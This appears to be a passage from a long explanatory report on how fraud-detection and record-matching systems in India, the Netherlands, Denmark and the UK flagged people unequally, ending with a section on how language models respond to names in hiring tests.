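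In West Bengal, about 3.2 million voters had no link to the old roll and were summoned to hearings. The Commission then ran its software on the voters who did have a link, looking for "logical discrepancies". According to The Reporters' Collective, the triggers include differences in names, implausible ages and many voters citing the same ancestor. By mid-December 2025, the software had flagged 13.1 million voters in the state, or 17% of the electorate.

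The table gives two breakdowns from different stages. The Wire published figures for a list of 13.4 million voters. Lokmat Times' *ECI gives breakup of 91.46 lakhs of 'logical discrepancy' cases during SIR* (2026) gives figures for 3 January, by which time officials had reduced the list to 9.146 million.

| Trigger | Flags, list of 13.4 million | Flags, list of 9.146 million |
|---|---|---|
| Name differs from the entry on the 2002 roll | 8.5 million | 5.1 million |
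| More than six voters linked to one ancestor | 2.36 million | 2.4 million |
| Parent less than 15 years older than the voter | 1.08 million | 0.475 million |
| Parent more than 45 years older (50 on the shorter list) | 1.93 million | 0.841 million |
| Grandparent less than 40 years older | not given | 0.3 million |
| Gender does not fit the name | 1.29 million | not given |

The first column adds up to more than 15 million, so some voters must have triggered several rules. The definitions also vary between sources. Lokmat Times, for example, puts the threshold for voters linked to one father at six or more, while the others put it at more than six.

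The Commission justified the family rule by telling the Supreme Court that seven people on the old roll had more than 100 voters linked to them, including cases of 310 and 389. Such numbers suggest that people were borrowing a stranger's entry. But only 8,682 people had more than ten voters linked to them, and only 50 had more than 20. A cutoff at ten would therefore have flagged between 95,000 and 180,000 voters, compared with over 2.3 million for the cutoff at six. Most of the extra flags fell on families with seven to ten voters. Rashid, Ray's host on the river islands, has five children and received a notice about his family's size. He submitted documents for all five, but officials still deleted two of his sons from the roll.

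The age rules, which flag people whose parents seem too young, have a similar weakness. The Wire points to the state's high rates of child marriage and early motherhood, and found that districts with a larger share of Scheduled Tribes, communities the constitution recognises as disadvantaged, tended to have more of these flags (a correlation of 0.64). Some of the implausible ages were misreadings. The economist Amartya Sen received a notice because the records seemed to show that his mother was less than 15 years older than him. The Wire attributes this to a misread Bengali digit in the 2002 roll, since the Bengali 4 looks like an 8.

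### How Bengali names became mismatches

Differences in names were the most common trigger. Most of West Bengal's old rolls are in Bengali. The Reporters' Collective found that the software converted the names on them into English letters, then compared the results with the names on voters' forms. A surname with a traditional English spelling, such as Xalxo, could fail the comparison even if nobody had misspelled it.

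The program also had to read the scanned pages correctly. An official told the Collective that nobody knew whether the digitisation was 95% or 60% accurate. If 95% means the share of characters read correctly, and errors occur at random, the program would read a 14-letter name without error only 49% of the time (0.95 to the power of 14). Such errors could affect people of any religion.

Other errors stem from naming customs that are more common in some communities. The Wire reports that many Muslims in the state have no fixed hereditary surname, and that Md or Mohammed, Sheikh or Sk, and Begum or Khatun may appear on some of a person's documents but not others. A child's last name may also differ from the father's. In the northern hills, Gorkha and tribal families may use clan names such as Subba and Limbu interchangeably. The Wire confirmed that officials had issued several notices solely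 because of the difference between Md and Mohammed or between Sheikh and Sk.

Translation programs can also misread abbreviated Bengali names. Sabir Ahamed, founder of the Sabar Institute, a research organisation in Kolkata, gives an example in Alt News' *Others affected too but Muslims disproportionately targeted in Bengal SIR*. The Bengali roll shortens Abdul Jabbar to the first letter of Abdul, a mark like a colon, and Jabbar, which a translation program can turn into "Ah! Jabbar".

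Hindu names were also mismatched. In *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?*, Krishnan recounts that Kalyan Banerjee, a lawyer and member of parliament, told the Supreme Court that officials had listed his son as a doubtful voter because of confusion between the surnames Banerjee and Bandopadhyay. The Star mentions a Subol Chandra Das whose entry on the roll reads Subol Das. Ahamed says that upper-caste surnames rarely appear among the flagged, while Das and Mondal, which are associated with poorer groups, appear often. But Das and Mondal are also very common surnames, so a fair comparison would need the share of people with each surname whom the software flagged.

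Press reports often call the software AI, but it is unclear what, if anything, it learned from data. The triggers look hand-written, and the method for comparing names is undisclosed. However, reading scanned pages and converting text between scripts usually involve trained models, and guessing gender from a name requires at least a list of names. No report suggests that the Commission trained the software on records of ineligible voters, so the learned correlations described in the last section are probably not the cause.

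### From flags to deletions

An electoral officer had to sign a notice for each flagged voter, and a hearing followed, so a flag alone did not delete anyone. The Commission told the Supreme Court that officers signed notices "after application of mind" and that none were generated automatically. The Reporters' Collective disputes this. Two officers, each working with a few deputies, said they were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. One person signing 4,000 in an eight-hour day would spend about seven seconds on each. Another official said officers had the software print all the notices for an area. The Commission had allowed staff to disregard minor errors, but a booth officer said they sent notices even for a one-syllable difference because they would not risk a mistake.

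When the Commission published the roll on 28 February 2026, it marked 6,006,675 voters as "under adjudication", which suspended their right to vote until a judicial review, according to The Wire's *West Bengal SIR final electoral roll* (2026). The review found 3.2 million of them eligible and removed 2.7 million, so by the authorities' own account more than half of the doubts that had survived the hearings were unfounded. Some of the people removed may also have been eligible, since many had only failed to satisfy a reviewer in time.

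Deleted voters could appeal to tribunals, but the roll closed on 11 April, less than two weeks before voting began. The Supreme Court ordered the tribunals to finish by 21 April. The Quint's *Bengal* reports that the Sabar Institute then checked the records of all 80,719 polling booths and found 139 restored voters. Mohtab Sheikh, a Congress party candidate, was one of the few who appealed successfully. The tribunal accepted that the details of Sheikh's father were inconsistent but found no valid reason to exclude Sheikh. Ray adds that the chief minister who took office after the election declared that people deleted in the revision would also lose their welfare benefits.

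By the end, West Bengal's electorate had fallen 12%, from 76.6 million to 67.5 million, according to The Week's *More Muslim voters deleted than Hindus in West Bengal's SIR list* (2026). Most of the 9.1 million missing names belonged to people officials had recorded as dead, absent or moved, rather than people flagged by the discrepancy rules.

### Muslim and Hindu voters

Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, digitised 1,281,764 voter records from 1,568 PDF files covering six constituencies. The Commission did not publish flags by religion, so Alt News inferred each voter's religion from the name. It found that 42.2% of Muslim voters were under adjudication, compared with 3.5% of Hindu voters. Muslims made up 51.7% of voters in these constituencies but 92.6% of those under adjudication.

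| Constituency | Muslim share of voters | Muslims under adjudication | Hindus under adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manikchak | 49.4% | 50.6% | 1.2% |
| Mothabari | 69.5% | 54.2% | 3.0% |
| Samserganj | 82.0% | 55.1% | 2.3% |
| Baharampur | 26.9% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| All six, including Bhabanipur and Ballygunge | 51.7% | 42.2% | 3.5% |

Manikchak has almost equal numbers of Hindus and Muslims, yet 63,689 Muslims and 1,524 Hindus were under adjudication. In Baharampur, which used the same software and published its roll on the same day, the gap was much smaller. A Muslim voter was about five times as likely to be under adjudication in Manikchak as in Baharampur.

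This may be due to differences between polling booths. Alt News found almost no adjudication in some of Manikchak's booths and a great deal in others. If Hindus and Muslims mostly vote at different booths, a poor scan or an especially strict official could affect one group and not the other. Naming customs alone can't easily explain the difference, because Muslims in Manikchak and Baharampur presumably shorten Mohammed in much the same way. A bad scan of Manikchak's whole roll doesn't explain it either, since that should have raised the Hindu rate, which was lower there than in Baharampur.

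The adjudication list also reflects decisions people made after the software flagged voters. The software initially flagged 17% of the state's voters, but only about 8.5% were still in doubt in February. If officials cleared Hindu names more readily, or if Hindus more often had the documents they needed, the final gap would be wider than the one the software produced. To measure the software's own contribution, researchers would need the original flags and the reason each voter was flagged.

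The Wire's analysis of hearing notices reflects the software's output more closely, but it covers districts rather than individuals. It found a correlation of 0.79 between a district's Muslim share and the percentage of its voters called to hearings. In Murshidabad, where about 66% of people are Muslim, 30.2% of voters were called. In Bankura and Purulia, where about 8% are Muslim, 10% to 13% were called. Missing links to the old roll cannot explain Murshidabad's high rate, because voters there had linked themselves to it at an unusually high rate.

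District figures do not show who received the notices. If each group's rate were the same everywhere, the figures for Murshidabad and Bankura would imply that about 40% of Muslims and 7% to 11% of everyone else received notices. But Alt News's results suggest that a single group's rate can vary greatly from place to place. The Wire's statement that the Muslim share explains 62% of the variation between districts describes the correlation (0.79 squared) and does not rule out other causes, such as poverty, family size or the quality of the old records. The family rule may also matter, since the share of voters it flagged in a district had a correlation of 0.80 with the district's Muslim share.

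Scroll's *Muslims accounted for 70% of 27 lakh voters under adjudication* (2026) reports a Sabar Institute analysis that found 70% of the 2.7 million people removed after adjudication were Muslim. Ray puts the Muslim share of all 9.1 million deletions at 34%, compared with 27% of the population. These figures imply that Muslims made up about 19% of the other 6.4 million deletions, less than their share of the population. Unless one of the two estimates is badly wrong, the disparity arose in the part of the process that began with discrepancy flags, not in the removal of dead and absent voters.

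The Institute's local studies also found that Muslims were overrepresented among deleted voters, though to very different degrees. In Nandigram, Muslims are 25% of the population but made up 95.5% of the deletions in seven supplementary lists, according to Scroll's *Bengal SIR*. In Bhabanipur, they were about 20% of the electorate but 40.1% of those deleted after adjudication (1,554 of 3,875), according to The Quint's *In Mamata Banerjee's Bhabanipur Seat, '40% of Deleted Voters Are Muslims'*.

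Evidence of a similar gap between women and men is weaker. BehanBox's *Over 61 Lakh Women Dropped from Bengal Voter Rolls* (2026) cites the Institute's finding that women made up 61.8% of voters who were deleted or under adjudication. In the later analysis of the 2.7 million, women's share was 51%, about what we would expect if sex made no difference. Name changes at marriage may still have brought many women to hearings where they could explain the change.

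All the religious comparisons depend on inferring religion from names, which is sometimes inaccurate. Alt News gives a confidence score for each classification and has made its records searchable. Random mistakes would put some Hindus in the Muslim group and vice versa, making the measured gap too small, so they are unlikely to have created a ratio of 12 to 1. But Alt News studied only six of the state's 294 constituencies, and its combined result may not hold for the rest.

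Ahamed believes that someone designed the software to mark Muslim names, but offers no evidence beyond the size of the disparity. Alt News says it does not claim to know the intent. Figures from other states suggest that the rules do not react only to Muslim names. In Madhya Pradesh, where Muslims are a small minority, the software flagged 23.5 million voters, or 41% of the electorate, which is more than twice West Bengal's rate. Bengali was not the only source of trouble either. The Wire's *In Haryana and Uttarakhand logical discrepancy haunts SIR* reports that 26.7% of Uttarakhand's draft roll was flagged, for reasons that included spellings and parents' ages. The rules flag ordinary records on a huge scale, but they could still flag Muslims disproportionately within any one state.

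### The Commission's replies and the Supreme Court

The Commission argues that rolls last revised intensively two decades ago contain dead people, duplicates and voters who have moved. Subrata Gupta, its special observer in West Bengal, admitted to The Wire that the software made mistakes, perhaps in 15% to 20% of cases where it had failed to link a voter to the old roll. Gupta denied that the software profiled any community and said that hearings could correct the mistakes. Hearings did correct many, but voters had to travel to them, some workers lost a day's wages, and people whose cases were still open in April could not vote.

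During the earlier revision in Bihar, the Commission told the Supreme Court that a program for finding similar entries had produced variable results, and that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates. It abandoned the program there, then introduced the discrepancy checks in the next round of states.

The Supreme Court has criticised the checks without striking them down or stopping the revision. In February 2026, according to The Star, it said that the software's standards were "not based on ground realities" because they made no allowance for early marriages, late children or large families. ThePrint's *6 kids too many?* reports that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether India was a country without child marriage. By September the software had flagged 17.6 million voters in the latest round, and Telangana Today's *Massive voter database cleanup flags 1.22 crore anomalies in Maharashtra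 SIR drive* (2026) reported 12.2 million for Maharashtra. Roy's *Delhi SIR* reports that on 22 September the court questioned the mechanical way officials were issuing notices in Delhi and suggested that the Commission publish answers to common questions.

On 28 October, the Commission's lawyer argued that the court had already examined and upheld every step, but the judges disagreed. They had upheld the revision in Bihar, where the Commission had not initially used discrepancies as a category, and had allowed the category in West Bengal only as an interim measure, according to Roy in *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*. They also urged the Commission to contact voters who might be missing from the draft roll, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court questions Election Commission on use of Form 6* (2026).

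The dispute was still before the court on 9 December. Patrika's *Supreme Court SIR Row Hearing Live Updates* (2026) describes petitions by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi and others, who want the Commission to answer 48 questions about how it approved each order. The Commission replied that the revision was lawful and that all three commissioners had agreed on every decision. But Hindustan Times had reported in September that two of the three had raised at least 14 objections.

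### Matching that allows for transliteration

Software can avoid many mismatches by accounting for how names change between scripts. The most direct way is to compare Bengali records in Bengali, so that Xalxo never becomes Khalkho. If conversion is unavoidable, a program can penalize edits that transliteration commonly produces less than other edits. If the penalty for replacing *z* with *j* is 0.1 instead of 1, the similarity of Mizanur and Mijanur rises from 0.86 to 0.99, while that of Rahman and Rahmat stays at 0.83. With a threshold of 0.9, the program then matches the first pair but not the second. For forms that share few letters, it needs a list of equivalents, such as Md for Mohammed and Banerjee for Bandopadhyay.

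With suitable penalties for spelling differences and a long enough list of equivalent names, a program could get all ten pairs in the earlier table right. This would prove little, because the designer would have chosen the settings to fit those pairs. The program would also need to treat expanded names with care, because once Md and Mohammed count as the same, a match on that name is very weak evidence that two records belong to one person.

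False matches are less of a danger in the voter roll than in Telangana. A voter has already identified one entry, so the program compares a single pair instead of searching through a million car owners. At the same hypothetical error rate of one in a million, the voter roll would produce an average of one false match per million voters, while the search of car owners would produce one per claimant. An impostor who chose an entry with a similar name would be more likely to match, so ages and addresses would still matter.

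Many of the mismatches in West Bengal seem to have been easy to resolve. A booth officer told the Reporters' Collective that half the people summoned at one booth would not have had to attend if the officer had been allowed to decide. Officials cut the list from 13.6 million to 9.146 million within weeks, although the Commission did not explain how. This is evidence that people who know local names can recognise them, but it does not show whether better software could do the same.

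Even perfect name matching would have left many of the flags in place, because names accounted for 5.1 million of the 9.146 million flags in January, or 56%. Most of the rest came from rules about ages and family size, which need different cutoffs or better evidence. Comparing spellings also can't show that Rina Das and Rina Mondal are the same woman before and after marriage, but a marriage certificate can.

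The Commission could test an improved program on the 3.2 million voters whom reviewers found eligible. It could count how many would have avoided a hearing and compare the results for Hindus, Muslims and tribal communities. It would also need to test the program on pairs of records that belong to different people, because a program that accepted every name would pass the first test.

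## How did ordinary family and living arrangements become signs of fraud?

Many benefits depend on where people live and with whom. A student who lives with their parents may get a smaller grant, and a single parent may lose money by moving in with a partner. Officials looking for fraud therefore check addresses and households, and they can come to suspect arrangements that are normal in some communities. The best-documented example is the Dutch check on student grants. People wrote its rules, and people also seem to have set the family-size cutoff in India's voter-roll revision.

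### A score for every student

The Dutch Education Executive Agency, known as DUO, pays students a higher grant if they live away from their parents. The difference in 2024 was about €206 a month for vocational students and €165 for students in higher education, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024). Some students claimed the higher grant while living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO gave every recipient a risk score and sent inspectors to visit a small share of them. *Auditing a Dutch public sector risk profiling algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO scored more than 350,000 students.

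Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned, traces the score to a pilot project in the eastern region of Twente. DUO's predecessor and local fraud investigators chose the criteria from experience, common sense and a manual search of student lists. They had noticed, for example, that some families registered their children at each other's addresses. In 2010, DUO set the weights using data on 934 students, but nobody documented how these students were chosen, and the formulas are missing from the surviving spreadsheet. If the 934 were mostly students whom investigators already suspected, the weights would have reproduced those suspicions.

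DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024) describes the algorithm as "trained" on investigators' experience. But it was a fixed formula, which did not learn from the results of checks:

risk score = *R*₁ × (*R*₂ + *R*₃).

*R*₁ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. *R*₂ comes from a table that combines the student's age with the distance between the student's postcode and the parents'. *R*₃ depends on the student's current age, age when leaving home and age when moving to the current address.

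Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk. Suppose *R*₂ and *R*₃ add up to 70 (an invented figure). A student at the lowest vocational levels then scores 84, which is high risk, while a university student of the same age who lives just as far from home scores 56, which is below the threshold.

DUO had a reason for each input. It estimated that younger students and those at lower levels of education lived away from home less often, and that students registered near their parents were more likely to be living with them. But the estimates for age and education concern how many students live at home, not how many lie about it, and most students who live at home never claim the higher grant. Distance is more relevant to fraud, since a false address is easier to keep up when it is near the parents' home. However, using distance also casts suspicion on everyone who really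 did move out but stayed close to their family.

### Who lived near their parents

DUO did not record students' ethnicity or origin. In May 2024, the national statistics office supplied totals for groups of students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to compare students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin. Students have a non-European migration background if they or at least one of their parents were born outside Europe. In 2014, this group made up 22% of the 248,650 students receiving the higher grant.

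The table shows their share among students with particular features in 2014 and the resulting Bayes factors, with all other recipients as the comparison group.

| Feature | Share with a non-European background | Bayes factor | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest vocational levels | 63.3% | 6.1 | Raised it |
| University | 13.2% | 0.5 | Lowered it |
| Less than 1 km from parents | 42% to 44% | 2.6 to 2.8 | Raised it |
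| 50 to 500 km from parents | 11.1% | 0.4 | Lowered it |
| Aged 25 to 50 | 43.2% | 2.7 | Lowered it |

Education and distance therefore worked against students with a non-European background. Age worked in their favour, but too weakly to cancel the other two effects. These students were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to end up in a high-risk category, at roughly 28% compared with 14%.

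The link between distance and origin also depended on the type of education. At the lowest vocational levels, distance was barely related to origin. Students with a non-European background made up 57.5% of those living within a kilometre of their parents and 53.5% of those living farthest away. In the other types of education, their share fell with distance, and among university students living more than 50 km from their parents it was 9.5%.

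### What the caseworkers added

Caseworkers chose whom to visit from a list of students for each region, working roughly from the highest score down, so a high score did not trigger a visit by itself. Their instructions were to look for students registered near their parents, with a family with small children, with elderly people who were not relatives, or in a home with less than 12 square metres per resident. They could also move a student up the list for being young and living with family. A student who lives with a brother or an aunt is legally entitled to the higher grant, as DutchNews points out.

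The instructions ruled out other households, such as couples, single parents and student houses. In 2013, DUO had checked 366 students in student houses in Groningen. It found little misuse and ran into practical and legal difficulties, so it reasonably stopped visiting such houses. But DUO never collected similar evidence on students living with relatives, so they remained under suspicion.

The next table follows students with a non-European background through the process.

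| Group of students | Non-European share, 2014 | Non-European share, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients of the higher grant | 22.0% | about 39% |
| High-risk score | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Selected by caseworkers | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 45.5% | 59.1% |
| Visited, misuse found | 86.3% | 75.8% |

In 2014, caseworkers selected students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Visits that found nothing wrong were 3.0 times as common in the first group, reaching about 1.3% of all its recipients, compared with 0.4% of recipients of Dutch origin. These percentages are close to the false positive rates, because few recipients in either group are likely to have misused the grant.

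Algorithm Audit gives enough detail to separate the effect of the score from that of the caseworkers. If caseworkers had picked students at random within each risk class (high, low or unknown), they would have selected students with a non-European background at about 1.7 times the rate for everyone else, or 2.1 times if all their high-risk picks had come from the very highest category. The actual ratio was about 6, so most of the gap arose after the scoring, when caseworkers chose students. Among students rated high risk, caseworkers selected about 12% of those with a non-European background and 2% of those of Dutch origin.

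In 2019, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than others to get a high-risk score (0.9 times as likely), yet caseworkers still selected them 3.6 times as often. The score's effect had changed because DUO did not know the parents' address for many of these students, such as refugees, and the formula put them in the "unknown" category. The score still put students born in the Netherlands to parents from outside Europe at a disadvantage.

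It is less clear how the caseworkers widened the gap. One likely cause is that their instructions counted distance a second time. In 2014, students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. The caseworkers' lists also showed each student's name. According to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (2024), the education ministry admitted that students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" were more likely to get a visit. They would have been more likely to get one even if no caseworker had read the names, because such surnames are correlated with the other features. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice among individual officials, but did not investigate how the gap arose at this stage.

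### Did the score find misuse?

DUO could argue that its checks worked, because they found misuse far more often than random checks did. DUO's checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, compared with 3.6% and 3.8% in random samples of students from 2014 and 2017.

The random samples also show whether the features predicted misuse, because neither the score nor the caseworkers influenced who was selected. The table groups the results Algorithm Audit reports. The 2017 sample contained only vocational students.

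| Students in the random sample | Misuse found, 2014 | Misuse found, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest vocational levels | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 4 of 53 (7.5%) |
| Higher vocational levels | 4 of 53 (7.5%) | 7 of 240 (2.9%) |
| Higher professional education | 5 of 150 (3.3%) | none sampled |
| University | 4 of 169 (2.4%) | none sampled |
| Aged 15 to 20 | 1 of 139 (0.7%) | 7 of 129 (5.4%) |
| Aged 21 or over | 13 of 248 (5.2%) | 4 of 164 (2.4%) |
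| Less than 5 km from parents | 10 of 71 (14.1%) | 1 of 92 (1.1%) |
| 5 km or more from parents | 3 of 250 (1.2%) | 7 of 140 (5.0%) |
| High-risk score | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 2 of 111 (1.8%) |
| All other scores | 7 of 338 (2.1%) | 9 of 182 (4.9%) |

In 2014, living near one's parents did predict misuse of the grant. DUO gave younger students higher risk scores, but the sample found more misuse among older ones. There was too little evidence on education to justify four different weights. By 2017, the pattern for distance had reversed, and students with high-risk scores misused the grant no more often than the rest. The reversal may be chance because there were so few cases, but the sample doesn't support using the score on vocational students. Even in 2014, the distance effect disappeared when Algorithm Audit looked at vocational students alone.

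In 2015, the government replaced the grant with a loan for new students in higher education, and vocational students soon became almost the only ones DUO checked. DUO considered adjusting its scoring formula to this new population but decided against it. For years, it therefore applied the formula mostly to the students for whom there was the least evidence that it worked.

A third of DUO's checks in 2019 still found misuse. Yet only 2 of 111 high-risk students in a random sample had misused the grant, so the true rate among such students was probably below 7%. Unless misuse rose sharply in the two years between the sample and these checks, most of the higher rate must have come from the caseworkers' choices or from the way inspectors judged what they found. Some of the household patterns in the instructions may well have been good evidence, but nobody tested them separately.

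Based on the 2014 figures, about 60% of completed visits to students with a non-European background found misuse, compared with 17% of visits to everyone else. In 2019, the shares were about a half and a third. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of cases in the first group mainly to excessive checking. If both groups had misused the grant at the 3.6% rate found in the random sample, DUO would have caught about half of the offenders with a non-European background and 2% of the others. Extra checking explains why there were more cases in the first group, but it doesn't explain why each visit was more likely to find misuse.

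Misuse may really have been more common in the first group. Caseworkers may also have based more of their visits to other students on weak suspicions, since three-quarters of the low-risk students they picked were outside that group. Or inspectors may have been quicker to conclude that students with a non-European background were lying. The random samples contained only 25 cases of misuse in total, too few to decide between these explanations.

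DUO's findings of misuse were unreliable. A change in the law had lowered the standard of proof, and DUO sometimes relied on asking neighbours whether they ever saw the student. According to journalists' figures cited by Amnesty International, DUO accused almost 10,000 students over the previous decade. More than 6,000 of them objected, and one in five objections succeeded. Students also won a quarter of almost 1,500 court cases. These error rates are high, given that DUO used its findings as proof that its method worked. But objections succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin, so the objection stage shows no sign that DUO's errors were concentrated in one group.

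### From a survey of lawyers to compensation

The system attracted little criticism until June 2023, although its criteria had been public since 2012. Three Dutch news organisations then asked 70 lawyers about clients DUO had accused. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* reports that 32 replied, and that the student had a migration background in 367 of their 376 court cases (98%).

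On its own, the survey was weak evidence. More than half of the lawyers did not answer, those who answered judged their clients' backgrounds themselves, and people who go to court may differ from others whom DUO accused. The national statistics later confirmed the survey's main finding, but with a somewhat lower figure. Students with a non-European background made up between 79% and 85% of those who filed objections in the four years examined.

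The education minister stopped the scoring at once and told DUO to select students at random. In March 2024, the government apologised for indirect discrimination. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reached a similar conclusion that November. DataGuidance reports that the authority found the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification, and PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) adds that DUO had never evaluated the algorithm. DUO had reviewed it after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's fraud model used nationality. But DUO checked only whether the score discriminated directly, and concluded that it did not because origin was not an input.

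In October 2024, a court annulled a decision against one student because DUO had used a discriminatory process to select the student. Two weeks later, the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, an average of at most €6,100 each, and reversed the decisions based on the system, including those against students who really had been living at home. The minister also planned to bring back some form of risk-based selection. A state commission on discrimination has since advised against this and recommended that the government stop using data-driven profiling in public services, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

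### Rotterdam's trained model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine-learning model that the consultancy Accenture had first developed, and investigated people with high scores. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and analysed it with the magazine WIRED in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model combined 500 decision trees, which the city had trained on the records of 12,707 people it had already investigated.

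The model used 315 features. They included age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships, children, housemates and command of Dutch. Another 54 recorded caseworkers' impressions, for example of a person's appearance or motivation. Some of these began as written comments, but the city encoded only whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism could have the same effect on a score.

The journalists changed selected features of a profile and kept the rest the same. The risk score generally rose when they made the person female, gave her children or changed her Dutch from fluent to poor. This shows how the model responds to a feature, but real people who speak little Dutch also differ from others in many of the other 314 features. The journalists therefore also compared groups of actual recipients, and found that people with poor Dutch were more likely to get a high score.

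Poor Dutch may well have predicted the label. The city's records did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, and someone who struggles to read a form in Dutch is more likely to fill it in wrongly. In that case, the feature would predict errors without saying anything about dishonesty, and an interpreter might prevent more of them than an investigator. The label also came only from people whom the city had chosen to investigate, so it could reflect the choices of earlier caseworkers. An outside researcher who reviewed the model's accuracy for the journalists compared it to random guessing. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after the city's own audit office had warned that it could produce biased results. (Amsterdam later tried to build a welfare model without these faults.)

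### Denmark's "atypical" households

Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, has disclosed much less. Amnesty's *Coded Injustice* counts up to 60 models for finding benefit fraud. One of them, Really Single, looks for hidden partners among people who receive a single person's pension or child benefit. It treats "atypical" living patterns as a warning sign, and these could include three-generation homes and married couples who live apart because one of them is disabled.

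Another, Model Abroad, is meant to find people who may have left Denmark while still claiming benefits. It estimates the strength of a claimant's ties to other countries and gives priority to people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Such ties are a much more direct sign of origin than the distance to a parent's house. A Danish pensioner with a holiday home in Spain may spend just as long abroad as someone with ties outside the EEA, but ties to Spain don't lead to priority.

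People with family abroad are probably more likely to move there, and an unusual combination of addresses may reveal a hidden partner. To justify the models, the authority would also have to show how often the people it flagged had broken the rules, compared with claimants selected at random, and whether ties abroad and living patterns still improved the predictions once it had accounted for travel or address records. Amnesty could not check this because the authority refused full access to its code and data and would not take part in a joint audit.

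The authority replied that using citizenship in a model does not count as processing sensitive personal data. Amnesty disagreed, because citizenship can reveal a person's ethnicity. The authority may be right about data protection law, but its reply does not address whether the models flag innocent migrants more often than other innocent claimants. It is also not known to what extent the models learned their criteria from data and to what extent officials wrote them.

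### Universal Credit in the United Kingdom

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning to look for fraud in applications for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The model learns from past cases and refers suspicious applications to staff, who decide what to do. In February 2024, the department examined whether the model treated groups equally. It released the results to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, and The Guardian published them that December.

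The department had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity". The model wrongly flagged people in some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover ethnicity, sex or religion. The department still considered the model reasonable and proportionate, and argued that human review protected claimants from unfair treatment.

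The Dutch figures are a reason to doubt that argument, since DUO's caseworkers made the disparity several times larger. British staff may do better, especially if they judge the evidence in an application instead of searching a list for odd households. To find out, the department would have to compare the groups before and after human review. The department has withheld the size of the disparities and the model's features, saying fraudsters could exploit them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model uses living arrangements or whether marital status predicts fraud among the people it refers.

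## How do language models respond to names and dialects?

Rotterdam's fraud model received each fact about a person as a separate feature, so journalists could change one feature and see the effect on the score. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives running text, so a name or a turn of phrase can affect its answer even though no designer chose names or dialect as a feature. Developers trained all the language models described below on huge collections of text and usually adjusted them afterwards using people's ratings of their answers. The makers of commercial models keep many details of this training secret.

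### From a name to a set of associations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Developers build this list by giving its own token to each string of letters that is common in a large sample of text. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of Emily, which can be a single token, and Emilee, which a model may receive as "Emi" and "lee".

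For each token, the model stores a list of numbers called a vector. During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Words that appear in similar texts end up with similar vectors, because similar predictions work for them. In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) explain that if the word "lazy" often appeared near Italian names, the vectors for "lazy" and those names would move closer together. When the model processes a passage, it combines the vectors of all the tokens, so a name can change how the model represents the surrounding text.

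Names can even outweigh plot when language models compare stories. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, compared three very short stories using 14 models that turn a text into a single vector. In the first story, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second tells the same story in other words about Jelani, and in the third Alejandro hunts the bird for food. In 13 of the models, the two Alejandro stories were more similar than the two with the same plot. This is only one example, but they also made 20 versions of each of a set of film summaries, changing only the names of people and countries. The average similarity between versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model, where 1 would mean that the names made no difference.

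### The name-swap test

Researchers measure the effect of names with a name-swap test, which changes only the name in a text and compares a model's responses. The method comes from an experiment on human employers. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, or roughly 9.7% compared with 6.5%. A later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points between similar applications to the same employer.

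Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the later experiment with language models in place of employers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in first and last names. They prompted each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

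The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The table shows how later models from the same two companies compare.

| Model | Released | Gap in callbacks (positive favours White names) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
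| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
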